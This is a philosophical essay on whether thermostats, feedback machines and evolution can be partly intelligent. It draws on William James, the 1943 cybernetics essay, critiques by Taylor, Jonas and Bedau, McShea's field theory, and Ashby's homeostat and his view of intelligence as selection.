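# Intelligence as a matter of degree: can feedback machines and evolution count as partly intelligent?

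## What would it mean for something to be partly intelligent?

The idea that intelligence comes in degrees is old, and so is the opposing idea that a thing either has a mind or lacks one. Both start from processes that reach a particular outcome more reliably than chance would. A stone rolls downhill and comes to rest in the valley. A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C through a cold night. A bacterium swims up a gradient of sugar. Natural selection, over many generations, produces an eye. A person plans a journey, misses the train and takes the bus. Almost everyone would agree that the traveller is intelligent and the stone is not. People disagree about where between the two intelligence begins, and whether it begins at any definite point.

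On the either-or view, a system is either a mechanism or a mind. A mechanism's parts and their causal interactions fully explain its behaviour, without reference to a goal. Aristotle attributed growth, sensation and movement to animals, but reason only to the human soul. Descartes went further and denied that animals have souls.

This view appeals partly because science got rid of many bad explanations by adopting it for inanimate things. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James remarked that nobody any longer imputes loves and desires to particles of iron or air, and that any end they reach is a passive result of what pushed them. The view also appeals because it keeps words useful. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reports the worry, among those who want a firm line, that a permissive enough definition extends cognition to any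 self-organising or responsive system and so makes the word trivial.

The main support for the continuum view comes from biology. Charles Darwin stated it most famously in *The Descent of Man* (1871): the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, however great, is "one of degree and not of kind". He thought the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the gap between an ape and a human, yet filled by countless gradations. He also pointed out that nobody can name the age at which a child becomes capable of abstraction. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) apply the same reasoning to a person's development from the very start. Every person was once an egg cell, which seems like a subject for chemistry, and embryology shows no discrete step at which the chemicals acquire a mind.

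Darwin's claim is narrower than the arguments later based on it. He compared animals only with other animals, all of which sense and respond as living things. Someone could accept his whole claim, draw a firm line just below the lamprey, and still call the thermostat a mere device. The egg cell extends the argument to something simpler than a lamprey, but it shows only that the change is gradual.

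### Goals, and more than one way to reach them

Some of the disagreement is over words. People use goal-directed behaviour, intelligence, cognition and consciousness interchangeably, though something can have one of them without having all four.

Goal-directed behaviour tends towards a particular outcome and corrects itself when something disturbs it. A falling stone doesn't meet this definition, because if a ledge catches it halfway down, it stays there. A thermostat set to 20 °C does, because when someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the room returns to 20 °C. But a marble in a bowl also rolls back when someone nudges it, so the definition is too broad. One way to narrow it is to require negative feedback, a form of control in which the difference between the current state and a target state drives action that reduces the difference.

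Intelligence requires more, and James's examples are still the clearest illustrations of what is missing. Iron filings sprinkled near a magnet fly to it, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card forever and never pass around its edge. Air bubbles released at the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface, but if a jar full of water is upside down over them, they stay under its closed end, although a short descent to the rim would free them. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. A frog under the same jar as the bubbles explores until it finds its way down and out under the rim. Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path to it without limit, whereas the filings follow a fixed path, and whether they reach the magnet depends on accident.

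James's test for the presence of mind was the "pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment". Pezzulo and Levin quote a neater formula, intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means, but describe it only as attributed to him. Defined this way, intelligence is the ability to reach the same goal by different means when circumstances change.

A system that can change its means to reach an end looks the same as one that merely arrives there until something blocks the path. On open ground, Romeo and the filings both move in a straight line. The thermostat also looks resourceful, but it has only one way to warm the room. If the heater loses power, the thermostat keeps closing a switch on a dead circuit, just as the filings stay pressed against the card. The traveller who missed the train could still take the bus, walk, or telephone to postpone. James's test therefore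 already suggests a matter of degree, since a system can cope with few or many kinds of obstruction and can have one alternative in reserve or a dozen.

Psychologists have made the blocked path into a standard experiment. An animal sees food or, in one early version, a dog sees its owner through a window, but a barrier closes the direct route and the animal has to go around. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, counted at least 127 such studies on at least 96 species. Wolfgang Köhler, who ran some of the early experiments with wire fences, found that dogs and chimpanzees usually went around, while chickens often tried to go straight through.

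Success at detours doesn't rank species reliably. Later experimenters found chicks only a few days old that managed detours impressively. Köhler's dogs could also fail badly, and the same dog could succeed at one distance from the food and fail at another. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts his observation that when a highly desired object lay directly behind the fence, the dog kept pushing at the wire.

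Both success and failure on the test are hard to interpret. Many species go round an opaque barrier more easily than an almost identical transparent one, which suggests that an animal may know the way but be unable to stop itself lunging at what it sees. Failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the animal has no alternative. An animal can also succeed by luck, if it bumps into the fence, wanders off and happens to get round. Some researchers therefore use only the first trial. In one experiment modelled on a test for chickens, robots "saw" a goal, turned their backs on it and had to pick one of four compartments, two of which led to it. Of 24 robots, 22 picked correctly, compared with about 12 expected from guessing, though none carried a map or any other record of where the goal was. Kabadayi and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't require a mental representation (an internal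 state that stands for something else and can be wrong about it), although the chickens may still use one.

One of James's difficult cases was a headless frog with acid on its right knee. The frog wipes the acid off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use its left foot instead, reaching the same end by a new means without a brain. Pflüger and Lewes, two physiologically minded writers of the time, took such movements as evidence of purpose. James declined to settle whether they were right, but he observed that if the criterion is the choice of suitable means, both simple reflexes and voluntary acts meet it.

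One response to the frog is to add an inner condition. James leans that way when he writes that in intelligent agents an idea of the unrealised end helps to determine what they do. The other response is to keep the outward test and accept that a spinal cord has a little of what it tests for. Chis-Ciure and Levin use the outward test in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, and it is the better starting point for thermostats and evolution. An experimenter can apply it to any system, whereas requiring ideas would rule out most of the interesting cases before anyone had examined them. Using it does mean calling some things intelligent that many people would not.

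Cognition is the taking in, storing and using of information to guide action. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat it as a looser notion that includes intelligence. The dog at the fence shows that cognition can occur without intelligence, because the dog sees the food and wants it but, for the moment, has no flexibility.

Researchers dispute whether cognition requires representations and whether anything non-living can have it. In *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) attributes cognition to all organisms, including bacteria, and to nothing else. Materials such as shape-memory alloys, which keep a trace of past conditions, have at most what she calls proto-cognition, because they do not maintain themselves and nothing is good or bad for them. By this definition, a thermostat does not have cognition, whatever it does. That conclusion depends more on how she defines the word than on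 any finding about thermostats, and someone with other purposes could define it differently.

Consciousness, in its most troublesome sense, is subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. Consciousness and the pursuit of goals can each occur without the other. A person lying still and daydreaming is conscious but pursues no goal that anyone could observe. James lists walking, buttoning and playing the piano among the things people do while their minds are elsewhere, and these acts achieve the same ends as when people do them with deliberate attention. He adds that an outside observer, who cannot see the consciousness that accompanies an act, might be unable to tell which acts had it.

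Current writers on simple organisms mostly treat intelligence and consciousness as separate questions, so calling a bacterium partly intelligent does not by itself imply that it feels anything. Dodig-Crnkovic credits bacteria with cognition and a kind of group intelligence but denies that they have subjective experience. Chis-Ciure and Levin make no claim about consciousness, though they think the possibility of consciousness outside brains should be taken seriously.

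### Three things "a continuum" can mean

Two people who agree that intelligence is a continuum may still disagree about nearly everything else, because the phrase covers three different claims.

The boldest answer is that intelligence has a single scale, like temperature, and every system falls somewhere on it. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose such a measure, based on how much more efficient a system's search for its goal is than a blind search. If a single scale exists, a bacterium must be more intelligent than a thermostat, less intelligent, or equally intelligent, and the only difficulty is measuring which.

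A weaker claim is that intelligence has several dimensions, and that a system can be high on one and at zero on another. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of the honey bee, which can navigate to goals across a large area but may remember and anticipate only over short periods. *A Detour Task in Four Species of Fishes* describes an older experiment in which dogs and squirrels had to get round a pole to reach a bowl of food. The dogs pulled at the leash and whimpered, and some fell asleep. The squirrels solved it at once, perhaps because they constantly make detours when moving from branch to branch, so it would be odd to conclude that they are cleverer than dogs in general.

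If the dimensions are independent, one system is more intelligent than another only when it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. In many pairs, neither system meets that condition, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. Solé and colleagues therefore prefer to place systems in a space with several axes.

The remaining claim is that the degree of intelligence depends on which description an observer finds useful. Asking what an escaped dog wants helps someone catch it, but asking what a thermostat wants doesn't help an electrician. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, calling the dog more intelligent than the thermostat means that the intentional stance is more useful with the dog.

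Chis-Ciure and Levin also accept a version of this. They treat a verdict about a system's cognition as a claim about which tools work on it, and they call such verdicts observer-relative. This fits their numerical measure better than it first appears to, because the observer chooses which problem to credit the system with solving, but the resources needed to solve it are then a matter of fact. Still, accepting one of the three claims is not a reason to believe the other two.

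### Vague boundaries

All three claims leave intelligence without an obvious starting point, but there can still be a real difference between the systems at the two ends. Similarly, there is no particular hair whose loss makes a man bald, yet a man with no hair differs from a man with a full head of it. If no step in an egg cell's development turns chemistry into mind, the boundary is blurred, but it does not follow that the egg has a small mind or that it has none.

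Baldness also illustrates an ambiguity in "partly intelligent". A man with thinning hair is a borderline case because competent speakers may call him bald or not, and no further fact about his scalp will settle it. Lukewarm tea, by contrast, clearly has a temperature, which is lower than that of boiling tea. Someone who calls a thermostat partly intelligent might mean that it is a borderline case for the word, which is a remark about usage. Or they might mean that it has a small amount of the ability in question, and then others can ask how many different means it has of reaching its set point (the temperature it keeps the room at) and what happens when one is removed. A scale of amounts can also have a zero, and a stone would be at zero because it has no goal to correct towards and no second route. The continuum view therefore doesn't imply that everything has a trace of intelligence.

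James thought "the boundary-line of the mental is certainly vague" and advised his colleagues not to be pedantic about it. One can also accept that the mental comes in degrees and still choose a threshold. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) places cognition on a continuum of organisational complexity, but also proposes four criteria that together mark its minimum, to separate cognitive systems from merely reactive or homeostatic ones. Legislators do something similar when they set the age of majority at eighteen. A person doesn't change much overnight on that birthday, but the difference between an adult and a child of six is still clear.

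## Can a machine built on feedback have a purpose?

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to help anti-aircraft gunners. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft's height, so a gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be, and the device had to predict that position from tracking data. The project did not succeed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. With the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, he and Bigelow wrote a seven-page essay that became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) claimed that some machines are "intrinsically purposeful".

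Scientists of the time distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve. It seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect, as if the drink I am about to have were pulling my arm towards the glass. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* traces this distrust to the success of Galileo's and Newton's mechanics, which convinced people that science needed only causes that come before their effects. Feedback offered a way to explain purpose without the future acting on the past. A homing torpedo turns left because the sound of a ship is louder on its left, and the turn changes what its microphones pick up next. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes this as present causes having present effects, but with the causation running in a circle.

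### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow begin by looking only at what goes into an object and what comes out, leaving aside how it works inside. They define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings that an outsider can detect. Since this definition covers almost everything, they divide behaviour into kinds.

They first call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, and passive if all the energy comes from outside. A thrown stone is passive because the throw supplied its energy. A soaring bird is also passive, because it controls energy that stays in the air around it.

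"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. The three reject the view that every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be random. A clock is designed for a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed to any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. They count a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it performs.

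They admit that this definition is vague, and even call it "operationally largely meaningless". They keep it because of how a person lifts a glass of water. The person chooses the end, bringing the glass to the mouth, but does not choose which muscles contract or in what order. This is odd support for a method that looks only from outside, because the evidence comes from our awareness of acting voluntarily, and nobody has that kind of evidence about a torpedo.

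Purposeful behaviour, then, may or may not use feedback while it is under way. When a snake strikes at a frog, or a frog at a fly, the movement is so fast that nerve signals probably could not travel from eye to brain to muscle in time to correct it. Rosenblueth and colleagues nevertheless hold that reaching any goal requires some signal from it at some time, and the snake could have received one before it struck. Their other example is harder to reconcile with this claim. Someone can set a machine to hit a lamp even if the machine cannot detect light, and only that person needs to see the lamp.

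Behaviour guided by feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but shows no sign of predicting where a moving source will go. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict either, since the strength of a smell indicates only distance. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction because the cat has to foresee only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still.

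Order of prediction is the closest the classification comes to a scale of intelligence. The three suspect that the nervous system of a rat or a dog cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, whereas humans may be capable of quite high orders, and that this difference may be part of the discontinuity between human behaviour and that of other mammals. They offer this as a possibility and report no experiment. Order of prediction also makes a poor general scale. An anti-aircraft predictor ranks above the cat because it has to predict the paths of both an aircraft and a shell, although it can do nothing else that a cat does.

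They also did not intend the whole scheme as a ranking. They wrote that each division arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and leaves "an amorphous remainder", and that one could equally well sort behaviour into continuous and discontinuous, or by its degrees of freedom. They wanted to ask the same questions about machines and organisms. They knew that the two differ greatly inside, in their materials and use of energy, and that some narrow kinds of behaviour belong to only one of them (no known organism rolls on wheels). But they had found no qualitative difference that would require separate methods of study.

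### A loop that works, and one that overshoots

Engineers had used negative feedback long before anyone connected it with purpose. The governor that James Watt added to the steam engine in 1788 has two metal balls spinning on a shaft. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and if it slows down, they sink and open it.

A numerical example shows what such a loop can do. Suppose that a room is at 12 °C and a device that can both heat and cool has a set point of 20 °C. Once a minute it measures the gap and changes the temperature by a fixed fraction of that gap. If $g_n$ is the gap after $n$ minutes and $k$ is the fraction, then

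$$g_{n+1} = (1-k)\,g_n$$

With $k = 0.5$ the device closes half the gap each minute, so the 8-degree gap shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. The table compares this with two stronger corrections.

| Minute | Half the gap (k = 0.5) | One and a half times the gap (k = 1.5) | Two and a half times the gap (k = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 °C | 12 °C | 12 °C |
| 1 | 16 °C | 24 °C | 32 °C |
| 2 | 18 °C | 18 °C | 2 °C |
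| 3 | 19 °C | 21 °C | 47 °C |
| 4 | 19.5 °C | 19.5 °C | −20.5 °C |

In the middle column, the room overshoots every time but still settles. At $k = 2$ it would swing between 12 °C and 28 °C forever, and above that the swings grow. Even in the last column, the device always corrects in the right direction, cooling the room when it is too hot and heating it when it is too cold, but it corrects by far too much.

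Too little correction is also a problem. If someone opens a window and the room loses 1 degree a minute, the device that closes half the gap lets the room settle at 18 °C, where it replaces exactly the heat being lost. Raising $k$ to 0.8 brings the room up to 18.75 °C. A stronger loop therefore resists disturbances better, until it becomes strong enough to create disturbances itself.

Delay can do the same damage, because the error may have changed direction by the time the correction arrives, and the correction then adds to it. *Traffic Dynamics*, a study of how cars follow one another on a highway, found that a following car accelerates in proportion to the difference between its speed and that of the car ahead, but about 1.5 seconds late. The constant of proportionality was about 0.37 per second. In theory, the motion of a long line of cars becomes unstable when the delay multiplied by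 this constant exceeds one half. The measured values give about 0.56, so ordinary drivers are on the verge of instability.

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine with this fault that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and misses by more each time. They noticed a very similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble with movement at rest. But when the patient tries to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

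This shared failure is better evidence than a shared success, because many kinds of device could get a glass to a mouth, but swings that grow as the target approaches are characteristic of a poorly damped loop. The three cautiously suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in voluntary movement. They had no measurements to support this claim about the patient's internal workings, which their official method left out. If the claim is right, some human purposes run on the same kind of loop as the torpedo, though there may be more to a human purpose than the loop.

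### Taylor's objections and the car that chases a man

The American philosopher Richard Taylor thought the essay had left the word "purpose" without its meaning. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a static object, such as a boulder in a stream, "behaves" whenever the things around it move.

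Taylor is right about the boulder, but this does little harm, because the boulder would then be classified as passive and the question of its purpose wouldn't arise. The definition of a goal has a more serious problem. A clockwork toy car crosses the floor and stops against the wall. It supplies its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to another object, so why isn't the wall its goal? Someone can always call the state in which a process ends its goal afterwards. One can exclude the toy because no signal from the wall guided it, but that relies on feedback, and "final condition" then adds very little to the definition. To that extent, I think Taylor is right that the definition admits too much.

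His other objection is that people can pursue goals that do not exist. They search for lost cities that nobody ever built, and a man can spend an hour looking for a ring that has gone down the drain. Their behaviour has a goal if any behaviour does. But the search can't end in a correlation with the city or the ring, and no signals from either can correct it.

A thermostat provides a partial answer. Its set point of 20 °C is a setting inside the device, and the device can work towards that temperature even if the room has never been that warm and never will be. So a feedback system can have a goal that is not an object in its surroundings. But one has to look inside the system to find that goal, and a set point only fixes the value of something the system can already measure. The man looking for his ring needs something more like a description of it. Taylor's objection proves that the goal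 cannot simply be the object pursued, but it doesn't prove that no machine could have such a description.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their earlier paper. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

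For as long as the chase lasts, perhaps none. The man swerves, the car swerves after him, and someone who wants to predict its path can treat both cars in the same way. But suppose that the man jumps into a river. The human driver can park, cross by the footbridge or go and wait outside his house. A car with nothing but a steering loop stops at the bank or drives in. This is the difference William James saw between Romeo and the iron filings, and it shows up in outward behaviour, so the example supports Rosenblueth and Wiener's method better than it supports their conclusion. One has to watch more than one chase. (A machine could also have ways of changing its own method when it fails, as the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's did, but feedback alone doesn't provide them.)

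Taylor replied again in 1950. He accepted their complaint that he had not said what he meant by purpose, and explained it in terms of desires and beliefs. He counted even a man's unexamined assumption that his chair will hold him as a belief. This account easily explains the missing ring case, since a belief can be false. It also shifts the disagreement to whether a thermostat could have beliefs, which philosophers later argued about at length.

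### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas raised a different objection in a 1953 critique of cybernetics. He accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A navy that fires a torpedo wants to sink a ship. The torpedo serves that purpose, but nothing matters to the torpedo itself.

The 1943 essay had already made a similar distinction when it said that a gun can serve a purpose without having a goal built into its performance. It treated the torpedo differently because a torpedo steers itself. Jonas grouped the torpedo with the gun. He argued that steering is only a more elaborate way of being useful, and that a machine can have sensors and motors joined by feedback and still have no concern with the result. In his view, living things have that concern because they have needs. An organism has to keep going in order to exist, whereas a machine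 still exists when it is switched off.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, revives this line of criticism and traces the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose back to Aristotle and Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, given by its maker or user, while an organism seems to have an intrinsic one, because its own activity is directed to its growth, survival and reproduction. Nahas argues that a goal has to originate in an agent to whom it can be ascribed. If so, cybernetics explained things in the wrong order. It used artefacts to make sense of organisms, but we can only understand what an artefact is for by starting from the agents who make and use it.

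A thermostat whose sensor reads 5 degrees too low illustrates his point. If someone sets it to 20 °C, it will hold the room at 25 °C and correct every disturbance as well as it did before the fault. Judged by behaviour alone, it has the goal of 25 °C and achieves it perfectly. We call it faulty only because the person who set it wanted 20 °C.

Jonas shows that we can't tell from feedback whose goal a system is pursuing, but he doesn't show that a manufactured thing could never have a goal of its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined that engineers might one day synthesise a cat in a laboratory. Such a cat would need food as much as any other, and it would be strange to say that its hunger belonged to the engineers. Jonas's argument depends on whether the outcome matters to the system's continued existence, not on where the system came from. The thermostat clearly fails by that standard,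 since it would go on existing if the room froze. A robot that had to find its own fuel would be a harder case, though Jonas could still reply that a robot without fuel is merely switched off.

### The marble in the bowl

Other philosophers tried to repair the cybernetic account without bringing in needs or agents. Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel identified two outward signs of goal-directed behaviour. The behaviour is persistent if the system gets back on course after a disturbance, and plastic if the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different paths. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90% water. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it, until the level is back near 90%.

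These signs improve on the "final condition" of 1943 because they rule out the toy car, which would go to the opposite wall if someone turned it round. But the marble in a bowl still meets them, since it reaches the bottom from any point on the side. A pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind also meets them. Nagel saw that if all such cases counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to nearly everything and so be superfluous.

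He therefore added that a goal-directed system must depend on independent variables, and Bedau tests several readings of that condition. If it requires only two independent influences on the behaviour, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because air temperature changes the length of the band. If it requires two independent forces that restore the goal, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet below also qualifies. A third reading requires the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other as well. The kidneys and muscles fail this test because each responds only to the water in the blood, yet the account should include them.

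In a subtler later version, Nagel proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction in a goal-directed system must come from how the system is put together, not just from the laws of nature. If Watt's governor is disconnected from the steam engine, the engine can run at any speed, whatever the spread of the governor's arms. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, since nothing brings it back if the bowl is shattered.

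The old division between active and passive behaviour is another way to exclude the marble. The marble has no source of energy and returns only because the nudge lifted it up the side, whereas a heater burns fuel to correct the temperature. But under this division a soaring bird is also passive, and a vulture that steers on rising air towards a carcass surely has a purpose, even if it never flaps its wings.

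Bedau thinks that further conditions of this sort will not help, because the problem lies in trying to describe goals in purely quantitative terms, without reference to value. His view is close to Jonas's, since keeping blood at 90% water is good for the animal, while a marble's resting at the bottom of a bowl is not good for anything. His counterexamples show that persistence and plasticity are not sufficient for having a goal. Both may still be evidence of one, just as a fever is evidence of an infection even though a hot bath also raises body temperature.

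### Guidance by a surrounding field

The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea keeps persistence and plasticity but asks what makes them possible. He answers that something larger, which he calls a field, surrounds the system and directs it. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient constantly drifts off course, but it remains inside the gradient, which still points toward more food. On this account, a system can start almost anywhere, wander, and still end up in the right place because the field is large. The torpedo is likewise surrounded by the sound spreading from a ship.

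McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, adds that goal-directedness requires the smaller thing to be partly free to wander under local influences and partly directed by the field. It drifts if it has too much freedom and has no errors to correct if it has too little. According to an abstract for one of his seminars, published by the Brussels research centre CLEA, goal-directedness therefore comes in degrees. McShea and Babcock likewise reject sharp divisions between systems that can intend or prefer things and systems that cannot.

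The Aeon essay *A new field theory reveals the hidden forces that guide us* says that the theory even explains falling rocks. Taylor would presumably have taken this as an admission that the theory is too broad. But if goal-directedness comes in degrees, a rock or a marble can have the same general explanation as a sea turtle and still be near the bottom of the range, because gravity leaves it hardly any freedom to do anything else. The theory would need a way to measure that freedom before anyone could say how near the bottom it is.

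Goals that don't exist are harder for McShea's account to explain. No field spreads out from a ring that has gone down the drain, so whatever guides a man's search for it must be in the man. McShea extends his argument to human wants and purposes, but only tentatively.

The field alone also doesn't determine a system's goal. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) discusses a dung beetle that moves away from the dung pile wherever it starts, and grants that it couldn't do this without its visual system, nerves and control of its muscles. Another insect in the same place, with different nerves, might use the same surroundings to head straight for the pile.

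## Is a machine that searches for its own solution more intelligent than a thermostat?

A thermostat cannot correct the way it controls a room's temperature. If an electrician connects two wires the wrong way round, a device that both heats and cools may heat the room whenever it is too warm, and it will keep doing this for as long as it has power. In the late 1940s W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from this kind of mistake without help.

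### The homeostat

The homeostat had four identical units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. A wire attached to the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. As the magnet swung away from the centre, the wire picked up a different voltage, and the unit sent out a current proportional to the swing. This current ran to coils in the other three units and pushed their magnets, which changed the currents those units sent back.

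Each connection had a strength and a direction, which determined whether a swing to the right in one unit pushed another magnet right or left. With some combinations of strength and direction, the four magnets settled at the centre and returned there when someone pushed one aside. With others, a small push grew as it went round the loop, and the magnets swung outwards faster and faster.

Ashby could set the connections by hand, but he also gave each unit a 25-position switch that changed the direction and strength of a connection. He took the values from a published table of random numbers, so he had not worked out any answers in advance. The four switches together had 25⁴ = 390,625 settings. A unit's switch stayed still while its magnet was near the centre. If the magnet swung more than about 45 degrees, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position, then kept moving at regular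 intervals until the magnet came back.

Ashby called this kind of system "ultrastable". It has two levels of feedback. On the first level, the magnets push one another back to the centre after a small disturbance, much as a thermostat restores a temperature. The second level depends on the essential variables, the quantities that have to stay within limits. In the homeostat these are the angles of the magnets, and in an animal they would include body temperature and water supply. When an essential variable crosses its limit, the second level changes the settings of the first. It keeps changing them, without calculating which setting would help, until the variable is back within its limits.

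In one of Ashby's recorded runs, he connected a single unit to itself through its switch. He pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. Then he reversed the connection, so that any swing now increased itself, and the magnet moved past its limit. The switch moved to a new position, which happened to work, and the magnet came back. When Ashby reversed the connection again, that position no longer worked. The next three failed and the fourth succeeded. In a run with two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second, and the switch then reversed the effect of the second on the first, which cancelled out his change.

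The same thing can happen to the room in the earlier example, where the gap between the temperature and the set point is multiplied by $1-k$ every minute. Suppose the limits are 5 degrees either side of 20 °C and the crossed wires make $k$ equal to −0.5. A room at 21 °C then keeps warming and passes 25 °C in the fourth minute. Because the room is now outside its limits, a switch picks a new $k$ at random. The first value, 2.4, overcorrects and sends the room down to 12.9 °C. The next, −0.2, cools it further, to 11.5 °C. The third, 0.6, brings it to 16.6, 18.6 and then 19.5 °C. The room is back within its limits, so the switch keeps this value.

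Ashby compared his machine with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary one backwards to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aeroplane, it will respond to every slight roll with a bigger one and keep doing so. An ultrastable pilot would do the same only until the roll reached a limit, and would then try other connections. Ashby therefore thought the mechanic could safely connect it at random. That seems optimistic, because three bad settings in a row don't harm a magnet but might well destroy an aeroplane. He did recognise the problem in living things, where the limits that trigger the search must lie well inside those the organism can survive.

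By James's standard, the homeostat can do something a thermostat can't, because it reaches the same end another way when the first way fails. Nobody has to foresee the obstacle. After finishing the machine, Ashby joined two of its magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he hadn't thought of when he designed it. The magnets became unstable, the switches moved, and the machine found a setting that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new setting relied on it.

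But the homeostat has very little memory. It keeps a setting that works, but when it moves to another it retains no record of the old one. If someone fits and removes the fibre ten times, the machine has to search each time its current setting fails, and there is no reason to expect the tenth search to be shorter than the first. Ashby compared ultrastable systems with a rat in an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer. The rat stood on an electrified floor and could stop the shocks by pressing a pedal. At first it jumped, squealed and bit the floor until it happened to hit the pedal, but after about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. The homeostat can imitate this single lesson, but it can't learn a second one and still have the first available.

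### Why a search has to keep its partial successes

The homeostat needed only a handful of trials in these runs, but it was a small machine. Battle, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, put the original design into a simulated robot and found that the search took longer with more units. The general difficulty is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts.

In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby calculated how long a search by trial and error could take. If a problem has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, and the only way to test a value is to try a complete combination, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to try. At one a second, this would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. Faster equipment hardly helps, since a machine that tested a million combinations every microsecond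 would still need more than 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. But if the machine can find the right value for each component separately, it has only 100,000 values to try, which takes a little over a day at one a second.

The contrast remains when each part has only two states, on and off. The last row of the table gives the lower bound that Ashby took from information theory, which applies when every test rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

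| How the search proceeds | 1,000 parts, 100 values each | 1,000 parts, 2 states each |
|---|---|---|
| All parts have to be right at once | 10²⁰⁰⁰ trials | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, or about 10³⁰¹ |
| Each part can be fixed in turn | 100,000 trials | 2,000 trials |
| Each test halves the possibilities | about 6,644 tests | 1,000 tests |

If a combination lock with 1,000 dials opens only when every dial is right, a thief who has set 999 correctly can't tell that only one is wrong. If each dial clicks when it reaches its number, the thief can leave that dial alone and go on to the next. To save time this way, a search needs some sign of partial success, and the parts of the problem must be independent enough that changing one doesn't undo success in another.

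The homeostat is somewhere between these two locks. A unit's switch moves only when its own magnet goes past the limit, so units within the limit keep their settings for the moment. But when one unit's setting changes, so do the currents reaching the others, and a setting that worked may stop working.

How many real problems have clicking dials is an empirical question. Ashby thought that many social and economic systems could be broken up this way, but he conceded that nobody had explored this adequately. His best evidence came from the engineer Claude Shannon, who had calculated how many contacts an electrical relay would need for a network to carry out every possible switching function. The number was absurdly high, but relays were still practical because the functions engineers actually want tend to have variables that fall into separate groups.

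### Intelligence as the power of selection

The same essay proposes what intelligence is, or at least what people want from it. Ashby said he did not intend to inquire into its "real" nature. People have problems and want answers, and any random process will produce the answers if it runs for long enough. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which can be written as 73 binary digits if each of its 13 places can hold any of 50 symbols. If a gas molecule's turns to the left and right, as it collides with others, stand for binary digits, then by Ashby's calculation the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second.

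Nobody calls the air a mathematician, even though it produces true equations, because it produces all the false ones as well. A child who doodles cos²x + sin²x = 1 would just as readily write cos²x + sin²x = 2. As the child learns mathematics, it stops writing the false versions, and so becomes less productive and more selective. Ashby concluded that people are wrong to admire geniuses for producing new ideas, which are easy to generate, and should admire how well they discard the bad ones. On this view, intelligence is the power of appropriate selection.

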